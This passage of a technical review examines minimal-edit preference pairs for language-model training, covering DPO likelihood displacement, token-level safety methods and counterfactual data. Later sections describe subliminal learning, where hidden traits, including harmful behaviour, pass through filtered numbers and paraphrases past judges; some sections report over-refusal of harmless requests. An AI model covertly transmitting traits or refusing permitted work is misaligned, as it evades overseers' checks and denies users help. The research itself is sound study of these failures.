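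The revisions in *RLHF-V* were much closer to minimal. Yu and colleagues wanted to stop models that describe images from mentioning things the image doesn't show, an error known as hallucination. People corrected about 1,400 answers from a model called Muffin by changing only the wrong passages. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, and most of the rest positions, numbers and attributes.

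Yu and colleagues used these pairs with a version of DPO that gives corrected passages more weight. It replaces the log-probability of a whole answer with

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma\,|y_c|$$

where $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the set of corrected ones. They set $\gamma$ to 5, so a corrected token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. Dividing by $N$ stops longer answers from getting higher scores.

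Human annotators found hallucinations in 74.7% of Muffin's answers to 146 test prompts before training and in 55.5% afterwards, a relative reduction of 26%. The 34.8% reduction in the paper's abstract covers only wrong objects, which fell from 33.6% of answers to 21.9%.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on an existing set of questions and answers about images, and this step alone reduced the overall rate to 65.1%, about half of that improvement. It did not reduce wrong objects, so that reduction can be attributed to the corrections. The extra weight on corrected passages mattered little, as plain DPO on the same pairs gave a rate of 57.5%, a difference of three answers out of 146.

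After training on only 200 corrected answers, Muffin hallucinated about as rarely as it did after training on roughly ten times as many pairs that people had ranked. Yu and colleagues attribute this to clearer labels and the absence of irrelevant differences. But the corrections were to Muffin's own mistakes, while the ranked pairs came from a project on another model, which could also explain some of the advantage. When Yu and colleagues used the corrections to train a different model, LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

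Small corrections should work well for this task because the image shows what is true and most of the errors are confined to a few words. A false premise about Norlanders can't be checked against an image, and the errors it causes aren't confined to a few words.

### Rewards for single tokens

Chen and colleagues use minimal edits to decide which tokens in a wrong solution to penalise. They gave Claude 2 a question, a correct solution and a wrong attempt by the model they wanted to improve. Claude 2 identified the first wrong step and repaired the attempt from there, following examples that changed very few words. A smaller model then learned to make the same repairs and served as the reward model.

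A low probability from the reward model marks a token as probably at fault, so the reward for the $j$-th token, $t_j$, is

$$R_j=\text{clip}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(t_j\mid q,s,\hat s,t_{<j})-0.5,\;a,\;b\big)$$

where $q$ is the question, $s$ the correct solution, $\hat s$ the attempt and $P_{\text{RM}}$ the reward model's probability for the token. The clip function raises anything below $a$ to $a$ and lowers anything above $b$ to $b$. For wrong attempts the limits are −0.1 and 0, and for correct ones they are 0 and 0.5.

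Suppose a wrong attempt contains "3 × 4 = 15", and the reward model gives "4" a probability of 0.95 and "15" a probability of 0.02. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives 0.45 and −0.48. Clipping changes these to rewards of 0 and −0.1, so training penalises only the mistake. In a correct solution, a token with a probability of 0.95 would keep its reward of 0.45.

In addition to reinforcement learning with these rewards, the method also uses a loss term that trains the model to imitate the repaired solutions, with more weight on the tokens that the repair added or replaced. The table shows the average accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model on four question-answering tests and four mathematics tests.

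| Training | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.70 | 41.04 |
| DPO | 66.43 | 30.11 |
| Reinforcement learning with one reward per solution | 64.61 | 40.86 |
| Fine-tuning with repaired solutions added | 66.30 | 42.96 |
| Chen and colleagues' full method | 68.61 | 44.31 |

The full method did best, but ordinary fine-tuning with the repaired solutions achieved more than half of its improvement in mathematics and two fifths in question answering. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method and evaluated each version on two mathematics tests and two question-answering tests. The full method scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than imitation alone on three tests and 0.4 points lower on the fourth, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing imitation cut accuracy on GSM8K from 58.15% to 7.35%, so penalising the right tokens was not enough to teach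 the model what to write instead.

Chen and colleagues left testing the method on harmful answers to future work. One obstacle would be that the reward model needs to see a correct solution. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, but the Norlander question could have many acceptable ones. The reward model would also inherit any weakness in the repairs it learned from. If those repairs only replaced insults, the model would give "it is in their nature" a high probability and therefore no penalty.

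Researchers can also look for the important tokens without making any edits. Dutulescu and colleagues, for example, protect tokens in the losing answer that also support good answers. In a further experiment, they grouped the good answers in the dataset by how each would change the model, then protected any token that matched one of the groups. The average score on their benchmarks was 47.94 with four groups, compared with 47.82 for the original method, and it was lower with two groups. Accounting for several kinds of good behaviour makes sense, but the gain of 0.12 points is tiny.

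### Pairs for safety training

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a method for training models to be safe with DPO, using pairs that come from sampling instead of editing. The method generates several answers to each prompt and scores them for helpfulness and harm. The better answer has the best combined score among those that are safe enough, and the worse answer is normally the most harmful in the sample. Both answers stay close to the model's usual style, but the method maximises the difference in harm between them and doesn't require them to share any wording.

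If none of the sampled answers is safe, the method discards the prompt. Revising one of them could keep the prompt in training by supplying a safe answer that the model would rarely or never produce alone. These prompts are also likely to be the ones where the model most needs correction, which is an argument for revisions of any size.

### A small change to the text or to the model

Small edits to the training text don't guarantee small changes to the model. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used SFT on the revisions, the model's answers on AlpacaEval became about 6,100 characters longer on average, a far larger change than the revisions had made. One possible cause is that they cut training answers off at 512 tokens, so the model may not have learned when to stop.

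In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) instead try to limit the change to the model. They argue that safety depends on a few tokens and that training that affects the whole vocabulary damages other abilities. Their three-step method uses no drafts or revisions.

The first step is to make a "teacher" model that refuses every request. The difference between a model's internal activity on 160 harmful instructions and on 160 harmless ones gives a direction, which is added to the model's activity at every token. The resulting teacher refuses the harmless instructions too.

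Li and colleagues use those refusals to identify the safety tokens. At each of the first five or seven positions in a refusal, they compare the probabilities that the teacher and the original model assign to every token in the vocabulary. They then give one vote to each of the 200 tokens that the teacher favours most relative to the original model. The 50 tokens with the most votes across all refusals form the set $S$.

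Finally, a copy of the original model (the student) answers 100 harmful prompts, eight times each. At every position in its answers, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{v\in S}p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $p_s(v)$ and $p_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$. The loss ignores the student's probabilities for every token outside the set. The restriction applies to the loss and not to the model's parameters, so training can still affect other tokens indirectly.

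The table shows the average share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer across seven benchmarks, and the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 → 0.91 | 71.68 → 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 → 1.48 | 68.90 → 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 → 4.06 | 63.61 → 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 → 3.54 | 63.64 → 63.18 |

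The method worked well on the Qwen models, although the seven individual scores for Qwen2.5-7B average 1.60, not 1.48. It did much less for the Llama models. A competing method reduced unsafe answers from Llama-3.2-3B to 2.74%, but also lowered its general ability by nearly six points. All four models already refused most harmful requests, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this because it strengthens an existing ability to refuse.

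General ability held up well on average, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 0.9 to 2.0 points for all four models. AlpacaEval is the test that most resembles everyday use, so the models may have become slightly less helpful with ordinary requests. Restricting the loss to the 50 tokens helped preserve ability. When Li and colleagues applied the loss to the whole vocabulary instead, average scores in mathematics and programming were lower, by 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.9 for Llama-3.2-3B.

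*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that developers fine-tune for other tasks after safety training. The method finds the tokens whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base model, and lets those probabilities change less than the rest during fine-tuning. When some of the fine-tuning data was harmful, attacks succeeded 5.75% to 9.27% of the time on one benchmark but 13.5% to 29.5% on another.

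A small change to the model can produce a large change in the text. If *SafeSteer* training led a model to refuse the Norlander question, the refusal would share nothing with the draft. It also wouldn't explain what is wrong with the premise, because the teacher only produces refusals.

The choice of tokens also matters when training is restricted to a few of them. When Li and colleagues looked at only the first token of each refusal, the set consisted of openings such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With seven tokens, it included words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which are closer to the reasons for refusing. When they instead chose tokens using answers from the original Llama-3-8B rather than the teacher's refusals, the set filled up with line breaks. Training on that set taught the model to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on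 one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

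## Can near-identical pairs make a model less safe?

Pairs of answers that are too similar can make a model less safe if the training method only compares the two, as DPO does. In a 2024 experiment, training meant to increase a model's refusals of dangerous requests cut them by more than half. The pairs in that experiment were not edited drafts, so how far the result applies to minimal edits depends on what made those pairs similar.

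### How the better answer can lose

Likelihood displacement is possible because the DPO loss depends only on how much the better answer's probability rises relative to the worse one's. Both probabilities can therefore fall, and whatever the two answers lose goes to other answers. Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in three ways, and a developer trains it to prefer a refusal with a reason over a curt refusal. The probabilities below are invented.

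| Answer | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason (better) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Curt refusal (worse) | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Dangerous instructions | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

In both outcomes, the better answer is 15 times as likely as the worse one, up from 1.25 times. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss therefore falls from 0.69 to 0.58 in both. But in Outcome B, the model gives dangerous instructions about two thirds of the time.

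Training can drift towards Outcome B because the loss works on a logarithmic scale. Halving the probability of the curt refusal from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the gap as much as doubling the probability of the better answer from 0.30 to 0.60. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the worse answer can dominate training for this reason. The effect is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists 11 papers that report it.

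The fullest study is *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), in which Razin, Malladi and colleagues named likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the better answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. They showed three small models a statement and asked each for a one-token answer on whether it would say it. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of words, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts.

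Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its steepest drop. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. This reversal didn't last, and by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, which is a separate token.

The other two models reversed less often. Words that differed in meaning from the better answer sometimes gained probability, but none was among the three biggest gainers in more than two runs, and this again happened only early in training. When the two words were opposites, such as "Yes" preferred over "No", the better word still lost probability, but mostly to other spellings of "yes". So similar pairs can briefly teach a model the opposite of what the developer intended, and the outcome depends partly on when training stops.

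### Why similarity matters

A model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and has another list for each token in its vocabulary. It scores a possible next token by multiplying the hidden embedding and that token's list entry by entry, then adding up the products. DPO moves the hidden embedding towards the better token's list and away from the worse token's list, so whatever those two token lists share cancels out.

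Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for denial and one for everyday use, with "No" at (3, 1), "Never" at (3, −1) and "Yes" at (−3, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels the denial numbers and leaves (0, 2). A step in that direction raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it raises the score of "Yes" twice as much as the score of "No".

The real lists of numbers have a similar geometry. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the lists for "No" and "Never" had a length of 0.16 along the list for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which favours the better token, so displacement isn't inevitable.

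For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,y_{w,<k}},\;\sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,y_{l,<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,y_{w,<k}}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the better answer $y_w$, and $|y_w|$ is that answer's length. The same notation applies to the worse answer $y_l$. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. The first term measures how similar the two answers are inside the model, and the second subtracts the better answer's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts more displacement.

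The theory gives each product its own weight, but Razin and colleagues set all the weights to 1 in the CHES score because more than two thirds of them were positive. They ranked pairs from two general preference datasets by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on groups with higher scores reduced the probability of the better answers more. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the answers' final embeddings predicted these reductions.

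### Safety training that backfired

The safety experiment used prompts from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, each wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

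Because the models already refused often, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. For example, one prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined in both answers and ended each with the same offer of other help, but after DPO it wrote the email.

On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on prompts the models hadn't trained on. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and usefulness doesn't explain the drop.

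Razin and colleagues then tried three changes. They added an SFT term to the loss, kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, or used "gold" pairs in which people had labelled one answer a refusal and the other a non-refusal. For the filtering, they divided the sums in the score by the answers' lengths, because the original score tends to be higher when the worse answer is longer. The table shows how the average log-probability of the better answers changed.

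| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Higher than with the SFT term |
| DPO on the gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering produced more refusals than adding the SFT term, even though the better answers still lost probability. That probability presumably went to other refusals. A developer who tracked only the likelihood of the better answers would have chosen the SFT term over filtering.

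Going by the published numbers, the filtered 5% was only about 18 of the 370 pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered the refusal rate again. The model also trained for much less time on the filtered pairs, which may account for some of the difference.

### How far this applies to minimal edits

The answers in these pairs were separate attempts at the same request, not a draft and its revision. In most pairs both answers refused, so the pairs provided no information about safety. Successfully correcting a harmful draft produces a pair with one harmful answer and one harmless one, and pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores.

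A correction that leaves the harm in place looks riskier. The Norlander draft and its one-word edit make the same prejudiced claim, much as two non-refusals both comply with a request. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates fell just as they did with the full data. By this reasoning, pairing the draft with the denial should be safer, but no one tested such pairs in these experiments.

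The evidence on wording is mixed. Edit distance didn't predict displacement in the general data, where training on even the most closely worded groups of pairs mostly raised the probability of the better answers. But the answers in one of those collections, UltraFeedback, came from different models, so few pairs would have differed by only a word or two. In controlled tests, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) found that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement, and Razin and colleagues accept that result for those settings. Close wording is therefore a warning sign, but the cause Razin and colleagues measured is similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers.

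A one-word edit also resembles the one-token experiment at the point where the texts diverge. After "Those Norlander", DPO raises the probability of "people" relative to "rats", but a third word could gain probability at the expense of both. That word could be harmless, such as "families", or as bad as the original, such as "vermin". The rest of the two texts is identical, so their hidden embeddings will often be similar. If the embeddings of each text added up to the same total, the CHES score would be 0. This is high, because less similar answers of the same length generally score below 0.

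### Remedies

Displacement comes from training the model to make the worse answer less likely, so a developer can avoid this form of it by training only on the revision. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a method that trains this way on the edited parts of a model's reasoning. The paper leaves a comparison with DPO to future work.

Developers who want to keep the comparison can add an SFT term, which rewards the model for making the better answer likely, not just more likely than the worse one. Besides the SORRY-Bench result, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports an experiment with such a term in which the better answers' reward stayed within 0.08 of zero while the worse answers' reward fell to −14.2. The experiment didn't include a run without the term, so it doesn't show how much the term contributed.

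Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the gap in the DPO loss:

$$\lambda\max\{0,\;-\Delta(y_w)\}$$

The penalty is zero unless the better answer has become less likely than it was before training, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. In the invented example, a $\lambda$ of 5 raises the loss for Outcome B from 0.58 to 0.70, slightly higher than before training, and leaves the loss for Outcome A at 0.58. The method addresses failures in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct and almost any displacement is harmful.

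*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces the weight on the worse answer by multiplying $\Delta(y_l)$ by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. With $f=0.9$, the gap is 2.30 for Outcome A and 2.19 for Outcome B, compared with 2.48 for both under plain DPO. The loss is now slightly lower for Outcome A, the safer outcome.

Yang and colleagues show that a step of DPO-Shift leaves the better answer with a higher probability than a step of plain DPO would, if a push on one answer tends to move the other the same way. This was true of 71.4% of the test pairs. The drawback is that for 81.7% of the pairs, the better answer's lead over the worse one grew less than it would have under DPO. They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. DPO-Shift outperformed DPO on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, after training on general preference data.

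Several newer methods also change how hard training pushes on the worse answer or on particular tokens.

- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a method that eases off once the worse answer is already unlikely. It targets the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability to whatever the model already favours. Razin and colleagues prove that squeezing can't explain displacement by itself, because the better answer never loses probability in the simplified model where Ren and Sutherland identified the effect.
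- *ACPO* (2026) concerns models that process images as well as text. In its comparison, DPO-Shift only partly stopped the better answers' decline, and they ended with about half the gain that ACPO gave them.
- Saini (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, removes very common tokens from the loss. In one dataset, 69 kinds of token made up 86% of the text that paired answers shared. Ignoring common tokens improved results on three tests of general helpfulness.

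*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO once the analysis corrected for the number of tests, which is a reason to be cautious about new variants.

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) offer a remedy and test safety more broadly. They trained models from eight families on a dataset of safety preferences. DPO and a safety-focused variant, SafeDPO, were among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, even though both clearly lowered the likelihood of the better answers in the model where they tracked it. But models trained with either method refused more harmless requests and gave poorer answers. Displacement may have moved probability towards refusals, which would explain both the safety and the excess caution.

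Suan penalises any large change in the probability of either answer. It came close to DPO on harmlessness without the extra refusals or the loss of quality. However, Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings and used default settings for the other methods, which may have given Suan an advantage.

Preventing displacement doesn't guarantee that training will work. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Portuguese-language model from complying with harmful requests. In one, the model learned to rank the training pairs almost perfectly, yet its answers didn't change. The tests were small, but they are another reason to judge safety training by what the model writes rather than how it ranks pairs.

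### The same pairs under different losses

The good results that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got from minimally revised pairs also depended on the loss, so they may not conflict with these failures. The pairs helped most with APO-zero, which makes the revision more likely, and did harm with APO-down, which makes both answers less likely. DPO's results fell in between.

The likelihoods on held-out pairs suggest why. DPO behaved like APO-zero for the first few steps, raising the revisions' likelihood. For the rest of training, it behaved like APO-down, the loss that did the most damage with these pairs.

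Likelihoods are only part of the explanation, however, and the differences between the paired answers also mattered. The likelihoods moved in much the same way when the better answers were GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers, but those answers usually made the model worse.

In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) compared six losses on the same mathematics problems. They chose problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 16 attempts and used a stronger model to correct its wrong answers with the smallest possible edits. In the table, the SFT term trains the model on its own correct answers, not on the revisions. Scores on the hard problems are relative to the best method.

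| Loss | Relative score |
|---|---|
| DPO on the edited tokens, with the SFT term | 1.00 |
| DPO on whole answers, with the SFT term | 0.92 |
| SFT on the revisions | 0.81 |
| DPO on whole answers | 0.78 |
| DPO on the edited tokens | 0.73 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers only | 0.16 |

Restricting DPO to the edited tokens did worse than ordinary DPO when neither had the SFT term, but better when both had it. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that comparing only a handful of tokens does little to make correct text more likely, so the restricted version benefits more from the SFT term, which does. None of the losses caused a collapse. Accuracy on held-out problems stayed between 88% and 94%, compared with about 95% before training.

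The same study compared edits of different sizes, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had not done. All the corrections were right, but two kinds rewrote more of the model's attempt. These produced only 54% and 45% of the improvement that minimal edits did. Accuracy on held-out problems was 91.6% with minimal edits and as low as 80.7% with the larger ones. This is direct evidence that smaller corrections train a model better in mathematics.

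*DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of pair quality that fits both sets of results. A pair scores well if one answer is much better than the other but the two are close in wording and in the probability the model assigns them. Deshmukh and colleagues' pairs fit this description because a small edit turns a wrong answer into a right one. Two refusals of the same request score poorly because they are close but hardly differ in quality.

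A program can check which of a model's mathematical answers are correct before the SFT term uses them. For harmful drafts, a judge would have to choose the safe answers. If the developer used the revisions instead, the SFT term would make everything in them more likely, including any harm the edits left in.

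## What does a model learn from the words that were left alone?

Suppose a reviser changes five words of a model's 100-word answer. SFT also trains the model on the other 95, which mostly encourages it to keep writing as it did. If those 95 words frame the subject in a harmful way, the developer is training the model to repeat that framing.

The kept words matter less than you would expect from their number, at least at first, because unlikely words add more to the loss. If the model gives each kept word a probability of 0.9 and each new word 0.01 (invented figures), the five new words account for 70% of the loss. That share shrinks as the model learns the new words.

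The choice of drafts can matter more. An unselected sample of a model's own answers teaches it very little, since it already writes that way, but developers usually revise the answers that went wrong. Suppose a model accepts the premise of the Norlander question in 60% of its answers and disputes it in the rest. A developer selects the answers that accept it, replaces the insults and trains the model on the results. All the targets accept the premise, so a model that fitted them perfectly would accept it every time. Each revision improves on its draft, but training on them has made the prejudice more common in the model's answers.

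In a preference pair, the shared opening words cancel. For the Norlander draft and its one-word edit, this leaves a gap in the DPO loss of

$$\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)=\big[\delta(\text{people})-\delta(\text{rats})\big]+\big[\delta(\text{claim}\mid\text{people})-\delta(\text{claim}\mid\text{rats})\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the change in a word's or phrase's log-probability since training began, and "claim" stands for "steal because it is in their nature". Suppose $\delta$ is 1 for "people" and −2 for "rats". If the claim becomes much less likely after both words, by the same amount, the gap is 3. If it becomes more likely after both, by the same amount, the gap is still 3. With $\beta=0.1$ the loss is 0.55 either way, so the pair gives the model no reason to drop the claim. The second bracket even slightly favours a model that makes the claim more readily after "people" than after "rats", which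 is the polite version of the prejudice.

### Reviews with the opposite verdict

The closest controlled evidence comes from classifiers trained on counterfactually augmented data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

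The table shows the percentage accuracy of classifiers trained on either about 3,400 ordinary reviews or half that many plus an edited version of each. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier that weighs individual words, and BERT is a small language model from 2018.

| Test | SVM, ordinary | SVM, with edits | BERT, ordinary | BERT, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
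| Edited film reviews | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The edited data slightly lowered accuracy on the original kind of review but improved it on unfamiliar text. Across five types of classifier and the last three tests, 14 of 15 results improved.

The improvement seems to come from words that the editors left alone. In the original reviews, "horror" was more common in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so simple classifiers treated both words as signs of the verdict. The editors had no reason to change them, so each word appeared in both versions of a review. If an unedited feature has the value $f$ in both versions, and the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, its total association with the label is

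$$f\cdot(+1)+f\cdot(-1)=0$$

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) tested a related explanation by adding noise to the text. They expected noise in the words that determine the label to hurt accuracy on unfamiliar text, and noise in other words to help it. The edited data showed this pattern clearly.

### Useful clues that nobody edited

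The same sum is also zero for a feature that matters. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe a picture caption about a lady whose two children are eating pizza. A classifier has to decide whether the caption supports the statement "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make the statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors only change the verb, "two" appears in both the true and false versions, and the classifier learns to ignore the number.

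Joshi and He show in a simple linear model that editing every valid feature teaches the model to ignore the irrelevant ones. But if the edits cover too few of the valid features, the model can do worse than it would have without edited examples.

They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, separately on sets of 1,400 examples. One set contained ordinary examples, and each of the others contained 700 originals and 700 edits of a single kind. The table shows accuracy on test examples that editors had made in different ways.

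| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions made the classifier better at insertions and much worse at every other kind of edit in the table. Training on phrase replacements hurt performance less, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others. On a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions, training on word replacements helped with every other kind of edit, so training on one kind doesn't always hurt performance on the rest.

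Editors' habits can also teach a model shortcuts. People often reversed a statement by adding "not", which strengthened the classifier's existing tendency to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. On a test designed to catch this error, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary examples and 49.6% after training on edited ones. Edited data helped with fewer than about 2,000 examples, but beyond that ordinary examples gave better results on unfamiliar text.

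These models classified text rather than writing it, so the results apply most directly to a harm judge. If a developer trained a judge on drafts labelled harmful and one-word edits of them labelled harmless, "it is in their nature" would appear under both labels. The judge would therefore learn to treat the phrase as unrelated to harm, and a pipeline using the judge would then accept revisions containing it.

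### Pairs of images

Minimal edits suit safety training better when each example has a single fault. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an image-editing model to make unsafe pictures safe with small changes, such as removing an insulting gesture. They edited only from unsafe to safe because an unsafe picture usually has one thing wrong with it. GPT-4o wrote the editing instructions from descriptions of what was unsafe in each picture, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether the edit had worked. It rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of those that remained. They ended up with 1,510 pairs.

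These pictures were harder for models to judge than ordinary ones. GPT-4o recognised 39% of the unsafe pictures in the pairs, compared with 46% of those in the collection they came from. Across the models tested, the most common mistake was to call both pictures in a pair safe. One model, LLaVA 1.5, also made more mistakes when its internal representations of the two pictures were similar.

Adding safe, edited versions of unsafe pictures to the training data helped small classifiers that had only 2 to 32 examples of each class. They became more accurate on ordinary pictures they had not seen. Kaushik and colleagues found the same benefit with reviews, but it depends on the edit removing everything that was wrong. A picture that becomes safe when a gesture is removed is like a draft whose only fault is a slur, whereas the Norlander draft has at least three faults.

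### Traits that pass through harmless text

Besides visible claims that the reviser failed to remove, text can pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) to tell a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a "student" model trained on the numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Number sequences from a teacher with broadly harmful behaviour also passed on some of that behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

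The effect is strongest when the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain why. If the two models started with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any text the teacher generated, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. Egan and colleagues extended the experiment to seven more tasks and again found that students picked up the teacher's favourite animal.

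The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it could vanish if the system prompt changed between training and testing. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with its training prompt but only 12.9% of the time with no prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. They concluded that the effect is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters.

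*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its parameters trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the parameters also passed on the preference strongly. Penalties that hold a model close to its starting point strengthened the effect too. A developer might choose such penalties, or a small add-on, to stop fine-tuning from changing the model in unexpected ways.

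### Paraphrasing and filtering

Gisler and colleagues asked whether a model's trait survives in ordinary prose when the meaning is fixed. They used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. They removed unfaithful paraphrases and any that mentioned the animal, then trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

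Training on paraphrases from a teacher prompted to love an animal raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on paraphrases from a teacher without such a prompt. Elephants and wolves gained about two points each, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant. The preference for dolphins also rose, by 18.1 points, when the teacher prompted to love dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted them. A second judge found that very few of these paraphrases had softened the insults, so altered meaning is unlikely to explain the result, although nobody checked the whole set by hand.

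Traits can also pass between unrelated models if the text can carry faint associations. In the 2025 post *subliminal learning across models*, researchers had Gemma 3 12B answer everyday questions with a hidden fondness for subjects such as New York City, Catholicism or Stalin. They removed any answer that a list of patterns or a model judge linked to the subject. Models from other families still picked up the fondness when trained on the remaining answers, though some trained on the Stalin answers came to prefer Lenin to Stalin.

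These answers still contained some content related to the subject. The New York set, for instance, repeatedly recommended public transport as a solution to climate change. Any one such answer is reasonable, and the bias is visible only across many of them. This is closer to ordinary framing than the number sequences are, and it shows how a reviser who checks one answer at a time can miss a slant.

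Paraphrasing the answers may not help much either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of data, reports that the two strongest defences tested, paraphrasing and filtering by a well-informed judge, each reduced the effect only slightly.

### Drafts, revisers and their traits

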